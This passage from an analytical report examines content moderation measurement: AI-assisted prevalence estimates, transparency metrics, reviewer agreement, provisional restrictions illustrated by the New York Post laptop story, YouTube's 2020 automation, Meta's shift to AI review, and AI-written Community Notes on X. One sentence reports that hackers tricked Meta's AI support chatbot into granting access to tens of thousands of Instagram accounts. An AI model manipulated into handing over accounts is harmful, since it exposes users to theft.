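How much the model helps depends on how often it agrees with people. Suppose that in a sample of 5,000 items, the model flags 140 and people flag 110. If both flag the same 95 items, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 9,000 items to get the same margin without the model. If both flag only 70 of the same items, using the model doesn't reduce the margin.

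For rare violations, the human sample may have to be large. Suppose 0.1 percent of views are of violating content, and a language model catches 90 percent of these but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless views. It then reports a prevalence of 0.19 percent, almost double the truth. If r is the share of violations the model catches and f is the share of harmless items it flags, the standard correction is

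true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This recovers the 0.1 percent exactly if f is known. But measuring an f of 0.1 percent to within half its value takes about 15,000 human labels, almost all of them on harmless posts. Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that label the sample are similar to those that remove posts, both may miss the same violations, and measured prevalence would then be too low. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, and sends a random subset of the sample to human reviewers. Those reviewers should label each post without seeing the software's decision.

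### The figures platforms publish

Meta estimates its precision, the share of its actions that were correct, by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta has also said that its mistakes were less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. This figure is much lower because it is a share of all content, not just the content Meta acted on, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion items would still be 200 million.

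Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains how the company uses precision to estimate its number of mistakes. It measures precision for each type of violation, multiplies the error rate by the number of actions, and adds up the results. When a type has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader group, which can hide a problem with that type. If Meta removed 300 million spam posts with 95 percent precision and 8 million posts for incitement with 80 percent precision, the incitement removals would include 1.6 million mistakes. Using the combined precision of both types would give an estimate of only about 0.4 million.

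The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) requires them to report accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision, and recall (the share of violations that the software caught). Its instructions for these measures do not specify how to draw the sample. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results from the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025.

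| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful, and software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless ones. Its precision is 96 percent and its recall is 52 percent, like Facebook's. Its accuracy is 99.95 percent, only slightly higher than the 99.9 percent that software would score by removing nothing.

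Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers only have to check removals. To measure recall, they have to find violations among the posts that stayed up. If one post in a thousand is harmful, 600 random checks will usually find one or none. Platforms may therefore be tempted to count only the violations they already know about. TikTok appears to do this. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, the same figure TikTok gives for recall. If the two are the same measure, TikTok's recall leaves out every violation that nobody found. YouTube probably used another definition for its 0.15 percent figure, since its software would otherwise be missing nearly all violations.

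The largest platforms must also report these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help expose failures in smaller languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Appeals cannot supply the missing figures, because users choose which decisions to contest. Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million appealed decisions counted by the European Commission, but that is not the error rate for all decisions.

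### When the experts disagree

All of these figures assume that someone knows the right answer. For difficult posts, Meta may have two people label the same item, with a third to break a tie. The final label doesn't show whether the first two disagreed. Suppose reviewers check 600 decisions, and the experts agree that 9 were wrong but split over another 12. The error rate is between 1.5 and 3.5 percent, depending on how the disputed cases are decided, before allowing for sampling error. Checking more decisions would not narrow that gap. A platform could publish both figures and ask its policy writers to settle those cases.

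Simple agreement rates can make labelling look more reliable than it is. If two reviewers each label 3 percent of posts harmful, they will agree on about 94 percent of posts by chance. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 95 percent of posts, kappa is only about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pinterest conducts a review when kappa is low, because the policy may be ambiguous or the training may have failed.

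Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong. To catch this, Pinterest's specialists maintain a "golden set" of posts with carefully settled labels, and the company tests both reviewers and language models against it. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the golden set, they have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way and need retraining. The set deliberately includes many rare and difficult posts, so a reviewer who gets 10 percent of it wrong probably makes fewer errors in ordinary work. Measuring that ordinary error rate requires a random sample of the reviewer's own decisions.

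A change in labelling can shift the measured result as much as a change in the content. The measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows. The two ranges do not overlap, so a 95 percent range evidently doesn't cover uncertainty about the labels. Changes in the rules have a similar effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025.

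Experts are likely to disagree more about suspected influence campaigns, where a label may depend on secret intelligence or political judgement. But experts from the same ministry might agree because they share assumptions, so an outside panel would be a better check on their labels than a third colleague.

### When an alarm sounds

Pinterest compares average prevalence from one week to the next. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, it can typically detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5 percent, such as a rise from 0.100 to 0.106 percent. A larger change alerts a member of staff. Before anyone accepts the change as real, the system labels the same posts again and specialists examine the ones that affected the estimate most, in case the cause is a labelling problem rather than a new threat.

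Pinterest uses its sample only for measurement, so an alarm does not change what the enforcement software may do during the investigation. That is reasonable for a slow rise in prevalence, but if software has begun deleting twice as many acceptable posts, a three-day investigation allows three more days of wrongful deletions.

A platform could instead have the alarm reduce the software's authority automatically. In the earlier example, the platform could call an investigator at 21 errors in 600 checks and, at 24, also automatically stop the software from deleting that type of post on its own. With an unchanged error rate of 2 percent, chance would produce 24 errors about once in two years. The higher limit matters more as the number of alarms grows. If a platform had a separate alarm for each of the 240 combinations of 24 languages and ten rules, with 600 checks a day for each, it would get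 two or three false alarms a day at a limit of 21, but about one every three days at 24.

The right restriction depends on the type of error. If the software is deleting acceptable posts, it should need a higher score to delete. If it is missing harmful posts, raising that score would make it miss more, so it should instead no longer clear doubtful posts without human review. An alarm based only on the overall error rate doesn't show which error is occurring, so the platform has to take separate samples of removed posts and posts left up.

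Sending all the affected posts to reviewers could overload them. The restriction therefore has to be narrow, or the software must still be able to take a weaker action, such as showing a post to fewer people until someone can review it.

Opponents could also set off the alarm on purpose. They might publish thousands of acceptable posts that resemble banned propaganda, wait for the software to delete them, and start the real campaign once the platform has raised its threshold. Limiting the restriction to one type of post reduces what they can gain. Having a person decide when to restore the software's authority also helps, because that decision is less urgent than the restriction and there is time to find out what caused the errors.

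## Acting first and reviewing afterwards

A platform can restrict a suspicious post immediately and have a person decide later whether that was right. If the review queue is 40 minutes long, a harmful post does not circulate freely during that time, but an acceptable post that the software restricted by mistake stays restricted until a reviewer reaches it.

### Four arrangements

Platforms can put the review last in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds.

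| Arrangement | What happens at once | If nobody responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional measure | The platform restricts the post | The restriction ends at a set time | Software halves a post's distribution for two hours while it waits for a reviewer |
| Action with a period for objection | The platform gives notice of the action | The action takes effect | Software suspends an account after ten minutes unless a reviewer objects |
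| Final action open to appeal | The platform removes the post | The removal stands | Software deletes a video, and its creator has to ask for a review |
| Pause on a fast-spreading post | The platform slows the post, whatever it contains | Normal distribution resumes | A post with 50,000 shares in an hour drops out of recommendations for 30 minutes |

A restriction is provisional if the platform has to supply a reviewer to keep it in place. If the user has to start the review, the restriction is final, although people often treat such removals as provisional because the platform can reverse them. YouTube, for example, emails the creator of a removed video and offers an appeal, except when it removed the video on privacy grounds. If the creator does nothing, no person may ever look at the decision.

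A period for objection suits accounts better than posts, because the content stays up until the period ends. Giving an account's owner 24 hours to object to a suspension is reasonable if the account has been a nuisance for months. A post with a two-hour half-life would get nearly all its views before the 24 hours ended.

### When to restrict a post during review

Let p be the probability that a post is harmful. Let H be the harm that a harmful post would do during the wait for a reviewer, and C the cost of restricting an acceptable post for the same length of time. The platform should restrict the post during review if

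p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose p is 0.3 and H is 100, so the expected harm from waiting is 30. If C is 20, the expected harm from restricting the post is 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the platform should restrict it. If C is 60, the expected harm from restricting is 42, so the platform should leave the post unrestricted until a reviewer decides. The two expected harms are equal when C is about 43.

In both cases the post is probably acceptable. If the harm of restricting an acceptable post is 20, the platform should restrict all such posts under the rule, even though 70 in every 100 are acceptable. The rule also depends on well-calibrated scores. If the true probability of a violation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the expected harm would be 15 from waiting and 17 from restricting, so the platform would be restricting posts it should have left alone.

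C depends heavily on whether a late view is worth as much as a prompt one. A cooking video loses little value if people see it a day late, provided the platform then shows it as if it were new, but a report that a candidate has lied loses much of its value if people see it after they have voted.

Both H and C grow with the length of the review. If the platform hides a post with a two-hour half-life for 12 hours, the effect is almost the same as deleting it.

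A milder measure does not necessarily change the answer. If the platform halves a post's distribution instead of hiding it, it prevents about half of the harm, but a mistake also does about half as much damage. With C at 60, the comparison becomes 15 against 21, so restriction is still wrong. The milder measure helps only if it reduces the damage from mistakes by a larger proportion than it reduces the protection. For example, a platform might stop recommending a post to strangers but still show it to the author's followers, who are most likely to miss it if it disappears.

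### An expiry time and a reviewer

Suppose software restricts 120 posts an hour and reviewers can check 100. After a day, 480 posts are waiting. If 30 percent of them are harmful, the other 336 are acceptable posts that remain restricted only because nobody has reviewed them. Unless restrictions expire, some of these posts could stay restricted indefinitely, and the platform would in effect have deleted them without deciding to.

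An expiry time alone does not fix this. If restrictions last two hours and reviewers can check only 50 of the 120 posts restricted each hour, the other 70 restrictions expire without a review. About 21 of those 70 posts are harmful, and the platform has only delayed their spread. The other 49 are harmless and were restricted for two hours for no benefit.

The platform therefore has to limit restrictions to what its reviewers can handle. By Little's law, a team that checks 100 posts an hour can review every post before a two-hour restriction expires only if no more than 200 posts are restricted at once. When the number reaches 200, the software should stop restricting more posts, or replace a doubtful case with a more serious one.

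The expiry time also has to suit the content's half-life. A two-hour restriction may be tolerable for a YouTube video, but it would keep a typical post on X from most of its audience. If a reviewer needs more time, a named person could renew the restriction and give a reason. Renewal will nearly always be right for some content, such as a suspected video of child abuse, because the harm is so great.

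When a reviewer clears a post, the platform can make up for the delay by showing it as new. It should not do this for posts whose restriction ran out without a review, because that would also show harmful posts as new.

### Pausing posts that spread fast

A pause responds to how fast a post is spreading and requires no judgement about its content. Suppose a post has 10,000 views and the number doubles every 20 minutes. After an hour it will have 80,000. If a pause lengthens the doubling time to an hour, it will have only 20,000, so a reviewer who needs that hour can still prevent the other 60,000 views.

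Most fast-spreading posts are harmless, so a pause has to be very mild. If 2 percent of them are harmful and H is 100, the decision rule allows a pause only if C is less than about 2, compared with 43 when p is 0.3. Breaking news is among the fastest-spreading content, and delaying an earthquake warning could do far more harm than that.

Some platforms limit sharing permanently instead of pausing individual posts. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2020) said that it had set a limit of five forwards per message on Messenger, its chat service. It introduced the limit in Myanmar before the country's 2020 election and was about to extend it worldwide. Facebook called such limits a "proven method" of slowing misinformation, but gave no figures.

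A cap on forwarding could stop a message from spreading widely. If one recipient in ten forwards a message to 20 people, each copy leads to two more on average, and the chain keeps growing. If they can forward it to only five people, each copy leads to half a copy on average, and chains average only two copies, counting the first. Determined users can get around the cap by pasting the text into a new message, so it works better against careless sharing than against an organised campaign. The cap also applies equally to true and false messages, and it does not flag anything for review.

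### The New York Post story

In October 2020, Facebook used a provisional measure that went wrong even though it had an expiry time. On 14 October, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate, Joe Biden. The story alleged that Hunter Biden had profited from giving foreign contacts access to his father.

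For months, the FBI had warned platforms to expect a Russian operation that would leak hacked material about the Bidens. The House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024), a staff report produced under the committee's Republican majority, quotes a Facebook employee who wrote that morning that the story looked like "exactly the hack/leak scenario we'd expected". About six hours after publication, a Facebook spokesman announced that the story was eligible for fact-checking and that Facebook was reducing its distribution in the meantime. He called this part of their "standard process", according to the Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021).

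Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* mentions a "few hours". The House Judiciary Committee reports that Facebook halved the story's distribution for seven days, citing internal messages and testimony from Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs. The committee had a political interest in making the episode look serious, but Clegg's testimony is better evidence than a passing remark in a newsletter.

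*Facebook manually limited New York Post Hunter Biden story* (Conklin, 2020) reports that Facebook lifted the demotion when the independent fact-checkers did not rate the story. Facebook also confirmed that human moderators had ordered the demotion. *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020) describes a study of how consistently and quickly Facebook applied fact-checking labels in the first five days of that month. The study judged that the company was falling short.

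More fact-checkers might not have helped. Facebook employees suspected that Russia had hacked and leaked the files, but fact-checkers judge whether a story is accurate, and a hacked document can be accurate. Facebook had a separate policy on hacked material, but could not apply it without evidence of a hack. The House Judiciary Committee says that the company "contorted" its misinformation rules to get the automatic seven-day demotion. That description is hostile, but Facebook did demote the story pending a review that could not settle whether the files had been hacked.

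The evidence also changed within hours, but Facebook kept the demotion in place. On the day of publication, the FBI told the major platforms that it had nothing to suggest that the laptop was a hack or a leak, but did not tell them that it had the laptop and had authenticated it. Suppose that in the morning Facebook had put the probability of a foreign operation at 0.5, with H at 100 and C at 60. The comparison would have been 50 against 30, in favour of restriction. If the FBI's statement lowered the probability to 0.3, the comparison would have become 30 against 42, and Facebook should have lifted the demotion that evening.

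Executives considered lifting the demotion. Joel Kaplan, who ran public policy, called the company's handling of the story "outrageous" but warned that a reversal would probably leak and become a story itself. Clegg replied that a reversal would "create more headaches than it's worth". He also wrote that such decisions could affect how a Biden administration would view the company. According to Clegg's testimony, some people suggested cutting the seven days to five or six, while Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, wanted to keep the full period. If the demotion had lapsed after a day unless someone renewed it, nobody would have had to announce a reversal, and anyone who wanted to extend it would have had to justify doing so.

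The demotion lasted seven days, a long time so close to the vote. An employee noted on the first morning that 482 hours remained before the first polls closed, and the story was demoted for 168 of them. The House Judiciary Committee points out that more than 30 million Americans voted that week. This figure indicates how serious a mistake could have been, but not how many voters missed the story or would have changed their vote. According to Vice's *Facebook Failed Miserably in its Attempt to Stop the Hunter Biden Story*, the story spread despite the demotion, and the controversy may have brought it extra readers.

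Shorter demotions can lead to similar complaints. The Federal Election Commission considered a complaint about reduced distribution from 19 to 21 September 2020. The complainant argued that even two days had done serious damage because the election was near and a Senate race was close.

Twitter took stronger action against the Post's story but reversed most of it sooner. It blocked links to the story, even in private messages, and lifted the block the next day, but kept the newspaper's account locked until 30 October. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, had found the evidence ambiguous and recommended only that Twitter stop promoting the story, but his superiors overruled him. Twitter later narrowed its policy to confirmed hacks and began labelling such material instead of removing it.

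Facebook's parent company, Meta (2024), eventually said in a letter from Zuckerberg to the committee's chairman that the story was not Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". Meta added that it no longer demoted content in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. The Federal Election Commission had earlier dismissed complaints that the demotion was an illegal contribution to Biden's campaign, because it accepted that Facebook had commercial reasons for its fact-checking programme. The Commission did not address whether the demotion was wise.

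Platformer criticises Meta's new policy for letting hoaxes spread while they wait for a fact-check. The criticism is fair when a post is very likely to be false, because the decision rule then favours restricting it even if restriction does fairly serious harm. But Meta's policy is defensible if fact-checkers usually take days, because acceptable posts that are demoted in the meantime lose most of their audience. The Post case is a stronger argument for a short expiry time and a reviewer who can answer the right question than for giving up provisional measures. The question has mattered much less in practice in the United States since January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme there.

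The case is awkward for anyone defending against cognitive warfare, because the platforms suppressed a true story in expectation of a Russian operation, and Russia did not have to carry one out. The restriction itself then became a grievance that a hostile state could inflame with accurate information. A realistic estimate of C has to include the resulting loss of trust, which continues long after the post's distribution is restored.

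### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes two options. The company could limit its software to the number of cases that the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove more videos without human review and accept more mistakes, which is what it chose to do.

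The table compares the last quarter before the full effect with the first full quarter after it. The removal counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the second quarter's reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. All three sources use YouTube's own data.

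| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

These figures give an increase in removals of about 87 percent, although YouTube says that removals more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose much more, from about 260,000 to 921,000, because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in that category and in child safety. In terms of the decision rule, YouTube judged H so high that even a fairly low p justified removal.

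YouTube also reduced the harm from mistaken removals. It stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties that count towards the loss of a channel, for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident of a violation. It also assigned more staff to appeals. Creators still lost viewers when a video was removed by mistake, but they were less likely to lose their channel.

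The doubled reinstatement rate is good evidence that removals became less accurate, but not that software is worse than people at judging the same videos. YouTube lowered its standard for removal when it withdrew reviewers, and either change could have caused more mistakes. Reviewers normally clear millions of videos flagged by the software each quarter, so they had been preventing many wrongful removals. The software of 2020 is also a poor guide to how today's language models perform.

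### People who never appeal

Creators appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, although a larger share of the appealed removals turned out to be wrong. The number of appeals doubled mainly because the number of removals nearly doubled. An appeals team that tracked only the appeal rate would hardly have noticed a change.

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4 percent of those removed. If the appeal decisions were right, at least that share of removals were mistakes. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been more than 5.6 million mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 35, and only a random check of the unappealed removals could narrow the range.

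Appeals are popular with platforms because they save work. At 30 items an hour, reviewing every removal in the second quarter would have taken 380,000 hours, or about 730 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the appeals would have taken about 21 reviewers, and their time would have been well spent, since half of the removals they checked were mistakes. Videos may take longer to review, but the ratio would be the same.

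People who don't appeal may not understand the notice, may fear drawing attention to themselves, or may have posted something that will be out of date before anyone answers. Some may not realise that anything has happened, because a demoted post looks normal to its author. Appeals could also be limited. Facebook told the Senate that some users could only register that they disagreed, and that it looked again at individual decisions in "some cases".

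Disputes over fact-checks were slow as well. Facebook asked fact-checkers to respond to a simple correction within one business day and to a complex dispute within a few days, and distribution might take a few more days to recover. A news post can lose most of its audience in one day.

### The EU's rule on complaints

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users in the EU at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about removals, demotions and account suspensions. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the procedure can correct both false positives and false negatives. Small companies are generally exempt.

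Under the same article, a platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This rule does not cover the first decision, so software can delete a post in seconds without human involvement. The law therefore guarantees a human role only after the action, when it does not slow the response.

How much a person must do is less clear. On a strict reading, a person must contribute to the decision on every complaint, which would put them in the loop. On a looser reading, one employee could supervise software that handles thousands of complaints and step in occasionally. The looser reading fits the word "supervision", but if nobody looks at a particular complaint, it is hard to reconcile with the ban on solely automated decisions.

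Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Constantin reports that Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026 over alleged fraud and rejected an appeal a week later, writing "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin describes the appeal as automated. The rejection would appear to break the EU rule if no person took part. It might comply if an employee approved it in a few seconds, but that would hardly have helped the couple.

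The rule guarantees human involvement only to users who complain, so a platform could comply more cheaply by making complaints hard to file. The act's requirement that the complaint system be easy to access and use is meant to prevent this.

### Meta's move to AI review

YouTube relied on software as an emergency measure and redeployed reviewers as they returned to work, but Meta intends its shift away from outside contractors to last. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on those contractors. People would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police.

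The change has gone faster than that timetable suggested. Half of the review work was already automated by June, and the target for some formats is over 90 percent by the end of the year. The change could save billions of dollars, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises the Financial Times's report. Meta denies that saving money is the main purpose.

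In November, the employees who described "skeleton teams" to the Guardian also said mistakes had become harder to correct. One of them, quoted by Harrison Dupré, said even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach a person who can help. Another summary of the Guardian's report, bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), describes larger staff cuts than Harrison Dupré does, with some groups losing half or two thirds of their people.

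The employees are well placed to know whether colleagues have left and whether a difficult case can reach a person. They are less able to judge how often the software is wrong, because they mostly see the cases that cause trouble. Some may also want to protect their jobs, just as Meta has an interest in defending a change that saves it money.

The bdnews24.com article also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. But it may have received more reports because it became better known, and the count does not show how many takedowns were mistakes. Part of the period also came before Meta's announcement in March.

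Meta answers with the averages cited earlier, which are that its software made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. If the tests were fair, they are better evidence about the typical decision than any collection of complaints. They do not measure the total number of mistakes, which also depends on how many decisions the software makes. If it makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision but makes 20 percent more decisions, the total rises by about 4 percent.

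The averages also don't include whether mistakes are later corrected on appeal. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes and appeals correct 40 percent of them, leaving 600. Software that makes 13 percent fewer mistakes makes 870. If appeals correct only 25 percent of these, about 650 remain, and users are worse off even though the software is more accurate. In this example, appeals have to correct more than 31 percent of the software's mistakes for users to benefit. Meta's claim about accuracy and the employees' claim about appeals can therefore both be true.

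The same distinction applies to the wrongful bans reported in July. Meta's spokesman said its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. This is a good reason not to blame the newer models for those bans, but it does not excuse how Meta handled the appeals. According to Constantin, more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

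The case of Athenia Rodney, one of the banned users, shows how a human reviewer could help. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Software could have identified the material correctly and still led Meta to punish the wrong person. To discover this, a reviewer would have had to check who controlled the accounts, and the identity documents Rodney had sent could have helped. Constantin reports that nothing she tried worked until the New York Times intervened.

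Automated help can also be dangerous here, because someone who asks for an account back may be trying to steal it. In May, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number at about 20,000, and Constantin at 34,000. A platform that makes appeals easier for people like Rodney therefore also has to guard against impostors.

According to heise online, some insiders say Meta lacks adequate measures of how well the models perform, which Meta disputes. Meta could help settle the matter by publishing the error rate for each language, the share of appeals decided by a person, and how long appeals took. Human review of appeals is especially important because a model that mistakes a local joke for a threat may reject the appeal for the same reason it removed the post.

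## Human approval of machine-written notes on X

Since September 2025, Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, has let software write the notes that appear under misleading posts, but X shows a note only after enough people have rated it helpful. These people are in the loop, because a note that nobody rates never appears. A provisional measure, by contrast, lets software act before a person has decided. The post keeps circulating while the note awaits ratings.

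### How a note gets approved

X started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors are volunteers who have used X for at least six months and have a verified phone number. They begin by rating other people's notes and can later write their own, usually a few sentences with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to qualify as helpful and about five to qualify as not helpful. Until then its status is "needs more ratings", and only contributors can see it.

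At first, X showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, explain that contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side. X therefore adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for approval from people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula, which predicts each rating as

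μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous this rater usually is. The two f terms stand for the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's helpfulness score, i(note), is the approval that these terms cannot explain. X shows the note if the score is high enough.

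Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Two notes each get 90 ratings from the left and 10 from the right.

| | Average from the left | Average from the right | Simple average | Slant | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
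| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but the algorithm scores note B higher. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a good note can fail because too few people have rated it.

### The delay before machines could write

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 English-language notes on health posts, written up to August 2025. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, but for a tenth of posts it was over 49 hours. The first verdict, helpful or not, took a median of 7.2 hours more, and 87.9 percent of the notes never received one. Wu and colleagues add the two medians to get a delay of 17.6 hours, which is approximate because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians.

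Other studies give similar figures. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience. Only 13.5 percent of helpful notes appear by the post's half-life. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes came many days later.

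Somebody usually knew much sooner that the post was wrong. In another study in the review, 99.3 percent of misleading posts had drawn a debunking reply within two hours. However, anyone can post a reply without approval.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also found that helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours from writing to approval. Most of the 15.3 hours therefore passed before anyone had written the note that was eventually approved. This is a good argument for automating the writing, but even if software wrote every note the moment a post appeared, approval would still take about six hours.

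### What a late note can still do

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors had proposed notes between March and June 2023. X showed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose notes X never showed, weighted so that their views, likes, replies and reposts over time closely matched those of the noted post until the note appeared. The difference afterwards is an estimate of the note's effect.

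After a note appeared, the post got 46.1 percent fewer reposts than expected over the next 48 hours. Its total reposts, including those from before the note, were only 11.6 percent lower than expected. The effect on the total depended heavily on how quickly the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
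| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A note has almost the same effect on reposting by the people who see it, whenever it is added in the first two days, but a later note reaches fewer people. Even in the fastest group, about half of the reposts happened before the note appeared. The comparison between groups is weaker evidence than the overall effect, because posts that get notes quickly may differ in other ways, such as being more obviously false.

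Notes reduced views after they appeared by only 13.5 percent, because X keeps distributing the post. That reduction was 5.5 percent of all views, which implies that about 40 percent of views would have come after the note. This is twice the 20 percent suggested by the review's figure of 80 percent, perhaps because Slaughter and colleagues' average gives more weight to very popular posts. Later viewers saw the post with a correction attached, a benefit that a count of prevented views leaves out. But a correction does not completely cancel the exposure. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people who doubt a false claim when they first see it may still be more inclined to believe it later.

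Campbell (2026), in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, reported in July that X planned to message users about posts that receive a note. These messages could inform people who read a post before its note appeared, but they would not undo those people's reposts.

### Admitting machine writers

Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed that both people and language models should write notes but only people should rate them. They argued that trust in the system comes from who rates the notes, so people should still trust it when language models write some of them. X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025.

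Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They are on the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, which operates the system, so the paper is the operator's own account. Outside developers can connect their software to X, receive posts that may need a note, and submit drafts. A new writer first has to pass automatic checks on its last 50 notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, at least 98 percent must be free of abuse, and enough must appear to address the claim without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

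X sorts the posts into four feeds by how strongly users seem to want a note. Users can request a note explicitly, or show doubt by asking Grok, the company's chatbot, whether a post is true.

| Feed | Posts per day | Signal required | Median age of a post on entry | Share of posts with helpful human notes that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests | 10.1 hours | 24% |
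| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign of doubt | 3.1 hours | 73% |

A post usually enters the largest feed first and moves into the smaller ones as demand for a note grows. The smallest feed therefore has the highest concentration of posts worth a note, but its posts are also the oldest. A new writer can use only that feed. To use the largest one, its helpful notes from the past 90 days must outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100, so the writers with the best records see posts earliest.

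Each writer has a quota of notes that depends mainly on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, 15 percent allows 200, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4 percent are helpful and 9.0 percent are unhelpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4 percent and could submit about five notes a day.

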